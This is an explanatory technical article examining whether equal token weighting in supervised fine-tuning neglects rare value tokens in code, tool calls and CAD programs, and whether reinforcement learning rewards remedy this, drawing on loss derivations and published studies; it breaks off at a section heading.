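# Equal Token Weighting, Rare Values in Structured Outputs, and Rewards as a Remedy

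## What is the claim, and what does it rest on?

Language models are usually fine-tuned with equal token weighting, which means that every token of an example output counts the same in the training loss. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a word fragment or a few digits. Structured output is text that a machine will parse or run, such as code, a call to a software tool, a data record in JSON (a common format of named fields) or a program that describes a solid part for computer-aided design (CAD). In such text, a small share of the tokens contains the numbers, names and settings that determine whether the output is correct, and much of the rest hardly changes from one output to the next. Some researchers argue that equal weighting leaves those few tokens poorly learned, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own outputs, corrects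 the problem.

Three short outputs show the difference between value tokens, which give the details specific to each output, and boilerplate, which is nearly the same in every output of its kind.

| Output | Value tokens | Boilerplate |
|---|---|---|
| `ax.stackplot(x, cs_values, ere_values, labels=['CS', 'ERE'], alpha=0.8)` | `CS`, `ERE`, `0.8` | `ax.`, `labels=`, `alpha=`, brackets, quotes, commas |
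| `{"name": "order_food", "arguments": {"dish": "sopa de pollo", "quantity": 2}}` | `order_food`, `sopa de pollo`, `2` | `"name":`, `"arguments":`, braces, quotes |
| `cq.Workplane("XY").box(60.0, 80.0, 10.0).faces(">Z").workplane().hole(22.0)` | `60.0`, `80.0`, `10.0`, `>Z`, `22.0` | `cq.Workplane`, `.workplane()`, brackets, dots |

The plotting call comes from a script that *Breaking the SFT Plateau* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) prints as a sample of its training data, shortened here from three data series to two. The tool call is invented, but it is based on a failure that *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes: a user orders food in Spanish, the model picks the right function but fills in the arguments in English, and the order fails. The CAD line condenses an example from the documentation of CadQuery, a Python library for building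 solids, in which a block needs a 22 mm hole to hold a bearing. If 22.0 is changed to 21.0, the program still runs, but the bearing does not fit.

The distinction between values and other tokens is less clear than the table suggests. `stackplot` selects the type of chart, so it is arguably a value too, and the variable names have to match lists defined further up. *CODEBLOCK* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides tokens differently, grouping identifiers, literals, operators and function names as "core logic" and treating brackets, commas and colons as syntax. Any figure for how rare the values are depends on which tokens are counted as values.

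### How supervised fine-tuning counts tokens

A language model works by next-token prediction. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; the software around it picks one, appends it and repeats. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on pairs of a prompt and a reference output, and adjusts the model to make the reference tokens more probable. For a prompt x and a reference output of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the loss is

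L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the cross-entropy loss. *RA-CAD* (2026) gives it in this form for CAD code, and *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does so for JSON records, summing over the record's tokens but not the prompt's. During training, the model predicts each token from the reference's earlier tokens, so a mistake it would have made at token 10 doesn't affect its prediction of token 11.

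The loss is lower when the model puts more probability on the exact token that the reference has at each position. A reference token to which the model gives probability 0.99 adds 0.01 to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. The factor 1/T is the same for a closing bracket and for the diameter of a hole. The formula also has no term for how far a wrong number is from the right one. If the reference has 22, probability placed on 23 raises the loss exactly as much as the same probability placed on 95.

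Weighting every token equally does not weight every value equally, because models split numbers into tokens differently. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) gives the example of 578, which is one token in Meta's Llama 3 and three in Alibaba's Qwen 2, so it contributes either one term or three to the training loss. A model guessing evenly among all candidates incurs a loss of log 1000, about 6.9, on the single token, or log 10, about 2.3, on each of the three tokens, so the total is the same. The feedback differs, because three terms show which digit was wrong, while a single term gives no partial credit for correct digits. Both ways of splitting numbers are common. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama versions split numbers into digits, while newer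 Llama versions and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

Implementations also differ in what they average over. Fodeh and colleagues average within each output first, which gives a token in a short record more weight than one in a long record. Deng and colleagues pool the tokens of the whole dataset and divide once. Both methods weight tokens equally within an output, but only pooling weights them equally across outputs.

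### Learning from scores

Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores for its outputs, rather than having it imitate a reference output. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as training a model on expert-written answers, and reinforcement learning as updating it from its own generations to raise the expected reward. The model samples one or more outputs for a prompt, a reward function scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of high-scoring outputs more probable and those of low-scoring outputs less probable.

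Most of the work on structured outputs uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each with the group's own average. If R is the set of scores in the group, output i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight CAD programs for one prompt, one of them builds the right part and scores 1, and the other seven score 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the good program gets an advantage of 2.65 and each bad one −0.38. Had four of the eight succeeded, the advantages would be 1 and −1. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the update on prompts where nearly all samples succeed or nearly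 all fail. *Ortho2CAD* (2026), which trains a model to turn engineering drawings into CadQuery code, leaves the division out for fear of such biases. When all eight programs score alike, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing.

*DeepSeekMath* also puts SFT and GRPO into one formula, which helps state the complaint about SFT exactly. Both methods multiply the gradient of each token's log-probability by a coefficient and sum the results over the output. The coefficient is 1 for every token of every reference output in SFT, while in GRPO it depends on the output's score. The basic version of GRPO gives all tokens in an output the same advantage, which is a difficulty of its own.

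What the score measures is up to the designer. An outcome reward is one score for the finished output. *Ortho2CAD* runs the generated code and computes the overlap between the resulting solid and the target: the volume they share, divided by the volume they cover together. Many CAD datasets contain target solids with no matching code, and an overlap score makes them usable. A targeted reward instead adds up scores for named parts of the output. For tool calls, *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) uses

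R = max(0, 0.2 · format + 0.3 · names + 0.5 · arguments − 0.1 · surplus calls)

where the first three terms run from 0 to 1 and an output that does not parse gets nothing. A call to the right function with one of its two arguments wrong earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.75. Under an all-or-nothing variant, which the same study also implemented, that call earns 0, the same as a call to the wrong function. *CorrGRPO* (2026) separates the parts further and scores function names, parameter names and parameter values each on their own. Chauhan and colleagues compare three designs that run from nearly pass-or-fail to a separate language score for each argument.

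Targeted rewards generally need correct answers to compare with the parts they score. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, classes rewards based on such comparisons as "reference-based proxy rewards" and separates them from rewards based on compiling and testing a program.

### The argument from boilerplate

*Breaking the SFT Plateau*, by a team at the Chinese technology company Meituan, states the claim most clearly. The team studied chart-to-code generation, in which a model takes an image of a chart and writes code to reproduce it. They found that SFT stopped helping somewhere beyond two million training pairs. To explain this, they wrote that the "core drawback" of SFT is that it "treats every token in the target sequence with uniform importance". Plotting code is mostly boilerplate such as `plt.plot`, and critical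 information like data values and styling parameters appears infrequently. They therefore proposed reinforcement learning with "a reward function designed to prioritize the accuracy of such critical content".

The text-based reward makes priorities explicit by assigning 0.4 of the score to data values, 0.3 to chart type, and the rest to layout, titles and labels. A data value counts as correct if it is within 5% of the target. A separate reward checks whether the code runs, and in a second stage of training a larger model also judges how closely the rendered chart resembles the original.

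The passage provides less evidence than its confident wording suggests. Ma and colleagues offer it as a "likely" explanation for a plateau they had observed. In their experiments they vary the amount of data, the reward, the judge and the training algorithm, but they don't count value tokens or change the weights in the SFT loss. It is also not obvious that values are rare in plotting code. The script behind the plotting call above contains 21 data values and seven method names, besides its title and axis labels.

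Others share the diagnosis without the remedy. Deng and colleagues open with the same objection to uniform loss on code, and respond by applying the SFT loss only to selected pieces of each program. Fodeh and colleagues direct a related complaint at Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains on pairs of a better and a worse output: when two JSON records differ in only a few tokens, much of the update goes to scaffolding that both share. Their answer is an extra term for individual tokens that the model is unsure of. Neither group turns to rewards on freshly sampled outputs. So the step from "equal weighting is bad for values" to "use reinforcement learning" needs an argument of its own, and it seems best to take the claim apart into four statements that could be true or false separately:

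1. The average loss conceals errors in values.
2. Training gives value tokens too little signal.
3. Likelihood is not what the user cares about.
4. Rewards repair the fault.

The average loss L may hide errors from someone monitoring training, because it is one number for the whole output. They can check by computing the loss on value tokens alone and counting wrong values in what the model writes. If the average does mislead, better monitoring may be enough, since a token's share of the average and its share of the gradient are different quantities.

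Too little signal would be a fault in the updates, and it can be tested for without rewards. If this is the fault, multiplying the loss on value tokens by a factor above 1, with everything else fixed, should improve the values. If they don't improve, something other than their weight is limiting them.

No choice of token weights would remove the mismatch between likelihood and usefulness. In *CoRoVA* (2025), a study of code completion across whole repositories, cross-entropy correlated only weakly with how often completions matched the true code. In CAD the mismatch runs in both directions. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Clarify Before You Draw* that even minor dimensional errors can violate a product's requirements, and such an error may involve a single token. Programs that differ much more can produce the same solid. Their sample program for a plate of 200 by 150 by 7 draws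 four line segments, joins them into a face and extrudes it, while *InCoder-32B* (2026) includes a similar block made with one rectangle command. Fine-tuning a model on the first method penalizes it for preferring the second, even when both give the same solid. Jiang and colleagues formalize this by writing the SFT gradient as a reinforcement learning gradient in which only an exact copy of the reference earns any reward.

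A rise in scores after reinforcement learning, the proposed remedy, would not by itself confirm the diagnosis. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning made the answer that most of a model's samples agreed on more likely to be right, but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was right. This suggests that it made correct answers more frequent when the model could already produce them. A similar gain on charts or tool calls would be useful, but it would not show that SFT had given the values too little training signal. The remedy also needs a reward that falls when a value is wrong. Yuan and colleagues warn that images and point clouds of a finished part are often too coarse to enforce exact dimensions, and the bearing block shows that overlap can be too coarse as well. If its hole is drilled at 21 mm instead of 22, the overlap with the correct solid is still 0.992. The 5% tolerance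 that Ma and colleagues allow for chart data would also accept 21 in place of 22.

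## Does equal weighting starve rare values of training signal?

Under equal weighting, values that make up a tenth of a script's tokens can provide more than a tenth of the training signal. A token affects the model less when the model already predicts it well, and boilerplate is easy to predict.

For each token k in its vocabulary, a language model computes a raw score zₖ, known as a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

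pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If r is the reference token at some position, the loss there is

ℓ = −log pᵣ = −zᵣ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the last term with respect to zₖ is pₖ, and the term −zᵣ contributes −1 for the reference token only. So

∂ℓ/∂zₖ = pₖ − 1 for the reference token, and pₖ for every other token

As a vector, this gradient is p minus the one-hot target, which has a 1 for the reference token and 0 everywhere else. A training step moves the logits against the gradient, so it raises the reference token's logit in proportion to 1 − pᵣ and lowers the other logits by the same total. The quantity 1 − pᵣ is the token's pull on the model. A token that the model already predicts at 0.99 has a pull of 0.01, and one at 0.5 has a pull fifty times as large. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula and concludes that SFT updates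 the model most strongly on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

### A 200-token script

A script might have 180 boilerplate tokens and 20 value tokens. If the model gives each boilerplate token a probability of 0.99 and each value token 0.5, the boilerplate adds 180 × 0.01 = 1.8 to the summed loss and the values add 20 × 0.69 = 13.9. The values are 10% of the tokens but account for 88% of the loss. The table repeats the calculation for other invented probabilities and also shows the values' share of the summed pulls.

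| State of the model | Boilerplate p | Value p | Values' share of loss | Values' share of pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to the format | 0.6 | 0.1 | 33% | 20% |
| Boilerplate learned | 0.99 | 0.5 | 88% | 85% |
| Boilerplate varies in style | 0.8 | 0.5 | 26% | 22% |
| Both learned | 0.99 | 0.95 | 36% | 36% |

Summing the pulls is a rough measure, because all the tokens act on the same parameters and their effects can reinforce or cancel each other. Still, the first two rows suggest that boilerplate dominates while the format is new, then its pull fades as the model learns the format, and most of the remaining pull comes from the values. A model that was trained on a lot of Python before fine-tuning probably starts near the second row.

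Multiplying the loss on value tokens by 5 raises their share of the pull only from 85% to 97% in the table's second row, but from 22% to 58% in the third. The case for extra weight therefore depends heavily on how predictable the boilerplate is, and boilerplate that varies from one programmer to the next may not be very predictable.

Coding style is a good reason to take the third row seriously. Suppose four scripts in five draw their lines with `ax.plot`, one in five uses `plt.plot`, and nothing in the prompt indicates which to expect. The best a model can do is to be calibrated, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that match these frequencies, so it will still incur a loss at this position however long it trains. The 26% in the table is for a script that uses the more common style throughout, where the loss at each such position is 0.22. Averaged over scripts in both styles, that loss is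 0.50, and the values' share drops to about 13%.

That looks like strong support for the complaint about equal weighting, but this leftover loss doesn't push the model anywhere. When the script uses `ax`, the gradient on that token's logit is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. When the script uses `plt`, it is 0.8. The average is

0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

The stylistic remainder therefore adds noise to the gradient but does not shift its average. Kar (2026) makes the same point about plain gradient descent in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*: on average, a token's logit stops drifting once its mean predicted probability equals its frequency in the data.

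Noise can force smaller steps or larger batches, but averaging reduces it. The gradient in the example has a standard deviation of 0.4 at a single position and 0.05 when averaged over 64 independent positions. When the prompt fully determines a value, such as the diameter of a hole that the user asked for, the right probability is 1. A model at 0.5 then gets a gradient of 0.5 in the same direction from every such example, and averaging does not reduce it. These values can therefore make up a minority of the loss and still account for nearly all of the consistent signal.

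This argument assumes that the model is already calibrated on style. If the training data follow a house style that the model has rarely seen, the boilerplate produces a consistent gradient until the model's probabilities match that style. The argument can also apply to values. Nobody can tell from an image of a chart whether the author set a line's transparency to 0.80 or 0.82, so a probability of 0.5 on the reference value may be the best the model can do from the image, and the large gradient from that value is then also noise.

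Li and colleagues point out that a low probability can mean that the reference contains something new, or that the model gives more probability to another wording that would do just as well. SFT corrects the model equally strongly in both cases. *MiLe Loss* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the second case with the sentence "I like playing basketball". A model might give "basketball" a probability of only 0.18 because football and golf would also fit, so the low probability doesn't mean that the word is hard to learn.

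### What weights do to the best prediction

Even where values do get too small a share of the signal, a larger share need not change where training ends up. Let q be the true distribution of the next token in some context, where the context includes the prompt and everything written so far. If all tokens at that position have the weight w, the expected loss there is

−w Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

The minimum is at p = q for any positive w, so a model that can fit every context separately would reach the same predictions whether w was 1 or 100.

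Weights that depend on which token turns out to be the reference are different. With weight wₖ for token k, the minimum moves to

pₖ = wₖqₖ / Σⱼ wⱼqⱼ

Weights of this kind can arise by accident when a developer gives more weight to digits. Suppose a model is writing a list of chart data digit by digit and has just written 22. Given the context, a comma follows with probability 0.9 and another digit with probability 0.1. With a weight of 1 on commas and 5 on digits, the probability of another digit that minimizes the loss is 0.5 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.36, so the model adds a third digit more than three times as often as it should. With a weight of 10 on digits, that probability rises to 0.53, and even a model that always picks its most probable token would write another digit when a comma is more likely to be correct. Giving the comma that ends a number the same weight as the digits would avoid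 the distortion, because the weight would then depend only on what came before. The distortion also disappears where the prompt fully determines the next token, since weights can't shift probabilities of 1 and 0.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested target-dependent weights on chest X-rays. They treated missing a case of pneumonia as 99 times as bad as a false alarm and trained one set of neural networks with that weighting. They trained another set without weights and adjusted its predictions afterwards to reflect the same priorities. The second method achieved a lower weighted loss in every run and at every pass through the data, although only the first set was trained on that loss. The second method also did better with a different kind of network on CIFAR, a standard set of small labelled photographs.

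Their explanation is that the weights interfere with learning. Under the formula above, a weight of 99 turns a true risk of 10% into a prediction of 92%, and a risk of 50% into one of 99%. Nearly every uncertain case is pushed towards the top of the scale, so the model gains little by telling these cases apart. X-ray classification differs from generating programs and tool calls, but the formula applies wherever the reference token is uncertain. This is a reason to test for side effects before assuming that extra weight on values is harmless.

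### When weights still matter

The result that context weights do not change the best prediction assumes that the model can represent the true distribution. A model with limited capacity has to make errors somewhere, and the weights influence where. For example, when a straight line is fitted to points on a curve, putting heavier weights on the right-hand points makes the line fit that end better.

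In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues prove a general version for kernel ridge regression, a method that covers models from straight lines to highly flexible curves. If the family of models contains the true function, any weighting of the inputs leads to that function as the data grow. If it doesn't, the model converges to the best available approximation, which depends on the weights. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, when the model family contains the true function, unweighted training needs less data than weighted training to reach a given accuracy.

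It isn't obvious which case describes a fine-tuned language model. Its billions of parameters may give it ample capacity. However, many developers fine-tune only a small set of added parameters, and reading exact numbers off an image may exceed what the model can do. If so, weighting the value tokens more heavily could make the values more accurate and the style somewhat less so.

The length of training matters as well as capacity, because training stops long before it reaches any limit. In the best-known experiments on this, reported in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained neural networks to tell photographs of cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. Early on, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through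 the data, the effect had largely disappeared. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases.

They suggest this happens because a large network can separate its training examples perfectly. Once it has, it can lower the loss on all of them just by becoming more confident, without trading off one example against another. For simple linear models, earlier theory had shown that gradient descent then approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes, which depends only on where the examples lie.

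Byrd and Lipton also found exceptions. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect because it prevents confidence from growing without limit. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, also restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They thought this awkward for practitioners, because the strength of the weighting then depends on an otherwise unrelated setting.

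Later work mostly qualified this finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that, for linear models on separable data, weights leave the final boundary unchanged but affect how fast training approaches it. Their bound on the remaining distance is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. On non-separable data, the weights do determine the solution. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) traced the fading influence of weights to the loss function. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as confidence grows. With a loss that falls more slowly, weights keep their influence even in networks that fit every training example. The original limitation still holds for cross-entropy, and *Improved Balanced Classification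 with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) cites it as a reason to look for other losses.

Fine-tuning on structured outputs usually involves a few passes through the data, often with some regularisation, and developers tend to stop when results on held-out examples stop improving. That is much closer to the early phase of Byrd and Lipton's experiments than to their thousandth pass, so their headline result doesn't prove that weighting value tokens can't work. Weighting may well get the model to better values sooner, which may be all that matters if training is short. But if the benefit is only speed, it should shrink as training continues, which an experiment with weighted losses could check.

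### Rare words and rare roles

Much of the evidence that language models learn rare things poorly concerns rare token types, meaning vocabulary entries that seldom appear anywhere in the data. The tokens that make up values are often common. For example, a model that writes numbers digit by digit writes every dimension in a CAD dataset with the same ten tokens, which are among the most common in its training data. Only the role is rare, since just a couple of digits in a given program give the diameter of the hole. To get those digits right, the model has to connect the right place in the output with the right part of the prompt, and the overall frequency of the digit 2 doesn't help it do that.

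Other values do involve rare types. An unusual column name, a product code or a dish on a Spanish menu may contain word fragments the model has rarely produced. Numbers fall in between for models that have a separate token for every number up to three digits, because each of those tokens is much rarer than a single-digit token. The frequency studies are therefore relevant to some values and nearly irrelevant to others.

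Su and colleagues measured the perplexity of Meta's LLaMA with 6.7 billion parameters on tokens grouped by frequency. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. It was about 4 for the common tokens that make up 80% of the text, 14 for the next 15%, and 16 for the rarest 5%. Rare tokens are therefore harder to predict, but this doesn't show that they received too little training, because even a perfect predictor can assign a low probability to a rare word that does occur.

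In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They divided the token types into ten groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the text. The loss on the rarest groups hardly fell with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but it fell in every group with Adam, the usual optimizer for language models.

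A toy problem in their paper shows why. Suppose each token type has its own parameter, and the gradient for that parameter is proportional to the type's frequency. Training becomes unstable if the step size is much larger than what suits the most common type. If that type's parameter converges in one step, the parameter for a type a thousand times rarer gets only 0.1% closer to its target with each step and needs about 700 steps to get halfway. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running measure of its recent gradients, which largely cancels the effect of frequency.

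Kunstner and colleagues reproduced the gap with images, by adding about 10,000 very rare classes to a dataset of handwritten digits, and with a linear model. The gap appeared even when every step used the whole dataset, so random sampling wasn't the cause. Giving rare classes more weight helped SGD, but they note that it also changes the training objective.

This supports the idea that equal weighting can starve rare tokens, but it applies to an optimizer that few people use to fine-tune language models. Later work has mostly refined this finding. In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) analysed a model that predicts each word from the one before, with word frequencies following Zipf's law (the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k). To fit well, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows almost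 in proportion to vocabulary size. For sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam, the number grows with the square root of vocabulary size, which they estimate is a hundredfold reduction for vocabularies of ordinary size.

Adam may leave room for improvement. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the update across the directions of a whole weight matrix. When models had to memorise facts, both optimizers did well on common facts, but Muon did better on rare ones. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) found that Muon and AdamW, a variant of Adam, both consistently outperformed SGD on minority data in language, tables and images. Which of the two was better depended on the problem.

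Kar's paper complicates the claim that adaptive optimizers help models learn rare tokens. When a rare token appears, its gradient is large, but Adam divides the update by a running measure of gradient size, which is also large. That measure decays during the long gap before the token appears again, so the many small downward updates become relatively stronger. The token settles at a probability below its true frequency, and a smaller learning rate doesn't help.

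For a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar derives the size of the bias for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. It depends on

κ = (1 − β₂) / (q · B)

where q is the token's frequency, B is the number of tokens in a batch, and β₂ sets how long the optimizer remembers past gradients. At κ = 1 the token gets 77% of the probability it should have, and at κ = 10 only 3%. In a small language model trained on artificial data, Adam with β₂ = 0.95 gave rare tokens about 7% of their true frequency on average. Raising β₂ to 0.999 brought this to 94%.

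By this formula, the bias affects rare names much more than digits. In a batch of 16 scripts of 200 tokens each (3,200 tokens in total), with β₂ = 0.95, a digit that makes up 1% of the data appears about 32 times, so there is no long gap in which the bias could build up. A fragment of a product code that appears once in 100,000 tokens has κ = 1.6 and would get about two thirds of its proper probability. Kar warns that small-batch fine-tuning could put much of a vocabulary in this range, but also that the theory considers one token without its context. It is not yet known whether the effect is measurable in large models. If it is, a higher β₂ or larger batches would be an obvious thing to try before redesigning the loss.

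Weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each step, can also work against rare token types. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews with different amounts of weight decay. In their tabulated results, raising it from 0 to 1 increased the average loss from 0.051 to 0.068, and increased a loss that counts every token type equally from 0.066 to 0.163. These increases seem to overstate the practical damage. At a decay of 0.1, the loss that counts types equally was only 0.070, and accuracy averaged over token types stayed between 98.7% and 98.8% at every setting. The models became less confident about rare tokens but still usually ranked the right one first.

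Vocabulary size can also shift the balance between common and rare words. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) enlarged a small model's vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens and kept the training text the same. The loss per word fell by about 0.1 on the 2,500 most common words and rose from 11.2 to 13.4 on the rarest 20,000. The overall loss still improved, from 3.18 to 3.14, because the common words account for about three quarters of the total. So a model's training loss can improve while it gets worse at predicting rare words, which is what critics of equal weighting fear. This is a reason to worry about unusual names and codes in structured outputs, but it is much weaker evidence about a hole diameter written in common digits.

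## Can a low average loss hide wrong values?

A model can have an average loss close to zero and still get something wrong in most of the scripts it writes. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.999 to each of a script's 180 boilerplate tokens and 0.95 to each of its 20 value tokens. The boilerplate adds 180 × 0.0010 = 0.18 to the summed loss and the values add 20 × 0.0513 = 1.03. The total is 1.21, so the mean over 200 tokens is about 0.006.

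Each probability is conditional on the tokens before it, so the chance of reproducing the whole script is their product:

0.999¹⁸⁰ × 0.95²⁰ = 0.835 × 0.358 ≈ 0.30

If the software samples tokens at the model's own probabilities, only about 30% of the scripts match the reference exactly. This figure can be calculated from the mean loss L as exp(−200 × L), but few people multiply by the length when they read a training curve. A script twice as long with the same mix of tokens has the same mean loss, but only 9% of samples match the reference.

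The mean does not reveal where the errors fall. Three models with the same mean loss of 0.006 can handle values very differently:

| Probabilities of the reference tokens | Whole script right when sampling | All values right when sampling | Always picking the most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate 0.999, values 0.95 | 30% | 36% | Right |
| Every token 0.994 | 30% | 89% | Right |
| Boilerplate 0.999, one value 0.36, other values 1 | 30% | 36% | Wrong if a rival token has more than 0.36 |

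In the second row, most differences from the reference are in the boilerplate, where many may be harmless. In the third row, one value is probably wrong in most scripts, and more cautious sampling may make that worse.

Stylistic choices make small improvements in the values even harder to see in the average loss. Suppose ten of the boilerplate tokens are choices like `ax.plot` or `plt.plot`, each with an unavoidable average loss of 0.50. The mean loss is then 0.031. If the model raises its probability on each value token from 0.95 to 0.99, the mean falls to 0.027. That is a small dip on a training curve, but the share of sampled scripts with every value right rises from 36% to 82%.

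A low average loss does not mean that training neglects the values. In the original example, they account for 85% of the summed loss and about the same share of the influence on the model's updates.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, give a general version of the calculation. For an output of n tokens, of which k are "key", they write

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

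where e_key and e_non are the error rates on key tokens and on the rest. They are answering a well-known argument that language models must fail on long outputs, because an error rate of just 1% per token leaves only 37% of 100-token outputs correct. Their more hopeful conclusion depends on k growing more slowly than n, which they propose as a hypothesis and have not fitted to data. It looks doubtful for structured outputs, since a chart with twice as many data points needs about twice as many value tokens.

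### How few tokens decide success?

*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) compared models built for long texts with Llama 2, which can handle only 4,096 tokens. Llama 2 had similar perplexity, although it could not use most of a long document. Among the long-context models, perplexity did not correspond to performance on most tasks, which included answering questions and writing summaries. A model can apparently predict most tokens from the text just before them.

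*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed LongPPL, a version of perplexity computed only on tokens that depend on distant text. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, about 9% of the tokens in natural text were of this kind. Perplexity on those tokens correlated at about −0.96 with task scores (negative because lower perplexity is better), while perplexity on the other 91% had essentially no correlation with them.

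To find the key tokens, a reference model scores each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the most recent part. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), which reproduces the method with a recent part of at least 4,096 tokens, counts a token as key if

log p(full) − log p(recent) > 2 and log p(full) > −2

The distant text must therefore make the token more than 7.4 times as probable, and the resulting probability must be above 0.135. According to *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), this minimum excludes tokens that stay hard to predict even with the full context.

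The share of key tokens can be much lower than 9%. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) used a similar rule on government reports and found that only 1.42% of tokens were key.

These tokens are also not the same as the value tokens in a script. Arbuzov and colleagues describe key tokens in general terms, without counts, as factual claims, logical operators, references back to earlier text and changes of topic. A hole diameter that the user gave 50 tokens earlier would not qualify as a key token under the formula, because the recent text already includes it. The finding is relevant to structured outputs mainly because it shows that an average can hide the few tokens that predict success.

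A low average loss does not always hide wrong values. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that ordinary perplexity tracks task performance well on short texts but less well on long ones. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested how well ordinary perplexity and LongPPL, which scores only tokens picked out as important, predict which ways of writing out reasoning steps are effective. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, against 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL. The reasoning was short, so it contained little of the distant text that LongPPL relies on. Many structured outputs are also short, so a rule for picking out important tokens has to suit the task.

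For code, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation*, measured "critical tokens" in functions that have to fit into an existing software project. They tested four open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. At each position they gave the model the correct code so far, and they labelled the token critical if it met at least one of these conditions:

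- The model's top guess was wrong.
- The model was very unsure, with an entropy (a measure of how widely it spread its probability) above 0.8.
- Later tokens relied on it heavily, as measured by the model's attention weights.

Between 5.08% and 10.62% of tokens were critical, depending on the model. Some of the examples are clearly values. One function needed `self.registry`, the name used in the project, but other methods produced made-up names such as `self.hooks`. Another needed one element of a command, but the model passed the whole command.

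However, the wrong guesses were mostly identifiers and keywords (words like `if` and `return`). In the smallest model, keywords were six times as common among tokens that were critical only because of a wrong guess as they were in the code overall. A keyword often determines what the program does next, so it is neither a value nor boilerplate in the usual sense. This complicates the claim about equal weighting, because some hard decisions fall on tokens that look like standard syntax.

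The range of 5% to 11% also depends on the definition. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly observe which tokens will decide whether the program works while the model is writing it. They use the three conditions as proxies, with the thresholds that gave the best benchmark results. The rate of wrong top guesses is easier to interpret. It was 3.29% for the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder and 2.43% for the 6.7-billion-parameter version, or two to three wrong guesses in a function of 100 tokens. Some of those guesses would have been harmless alternatives.

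Intervening at these positions provides better evidence that they matter. When a classifier flags a token as critical, the system searches the project for relevant code and has the model choose the token again. Without this step, the smallest model's first-attempt success rate on CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from real projects, fell from 20.0% to 17.0%. But the retrieved code stays in the prompt, so part of the benefit may come from its effect on later tokens.

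### What kinds of mistakes do models make in code?

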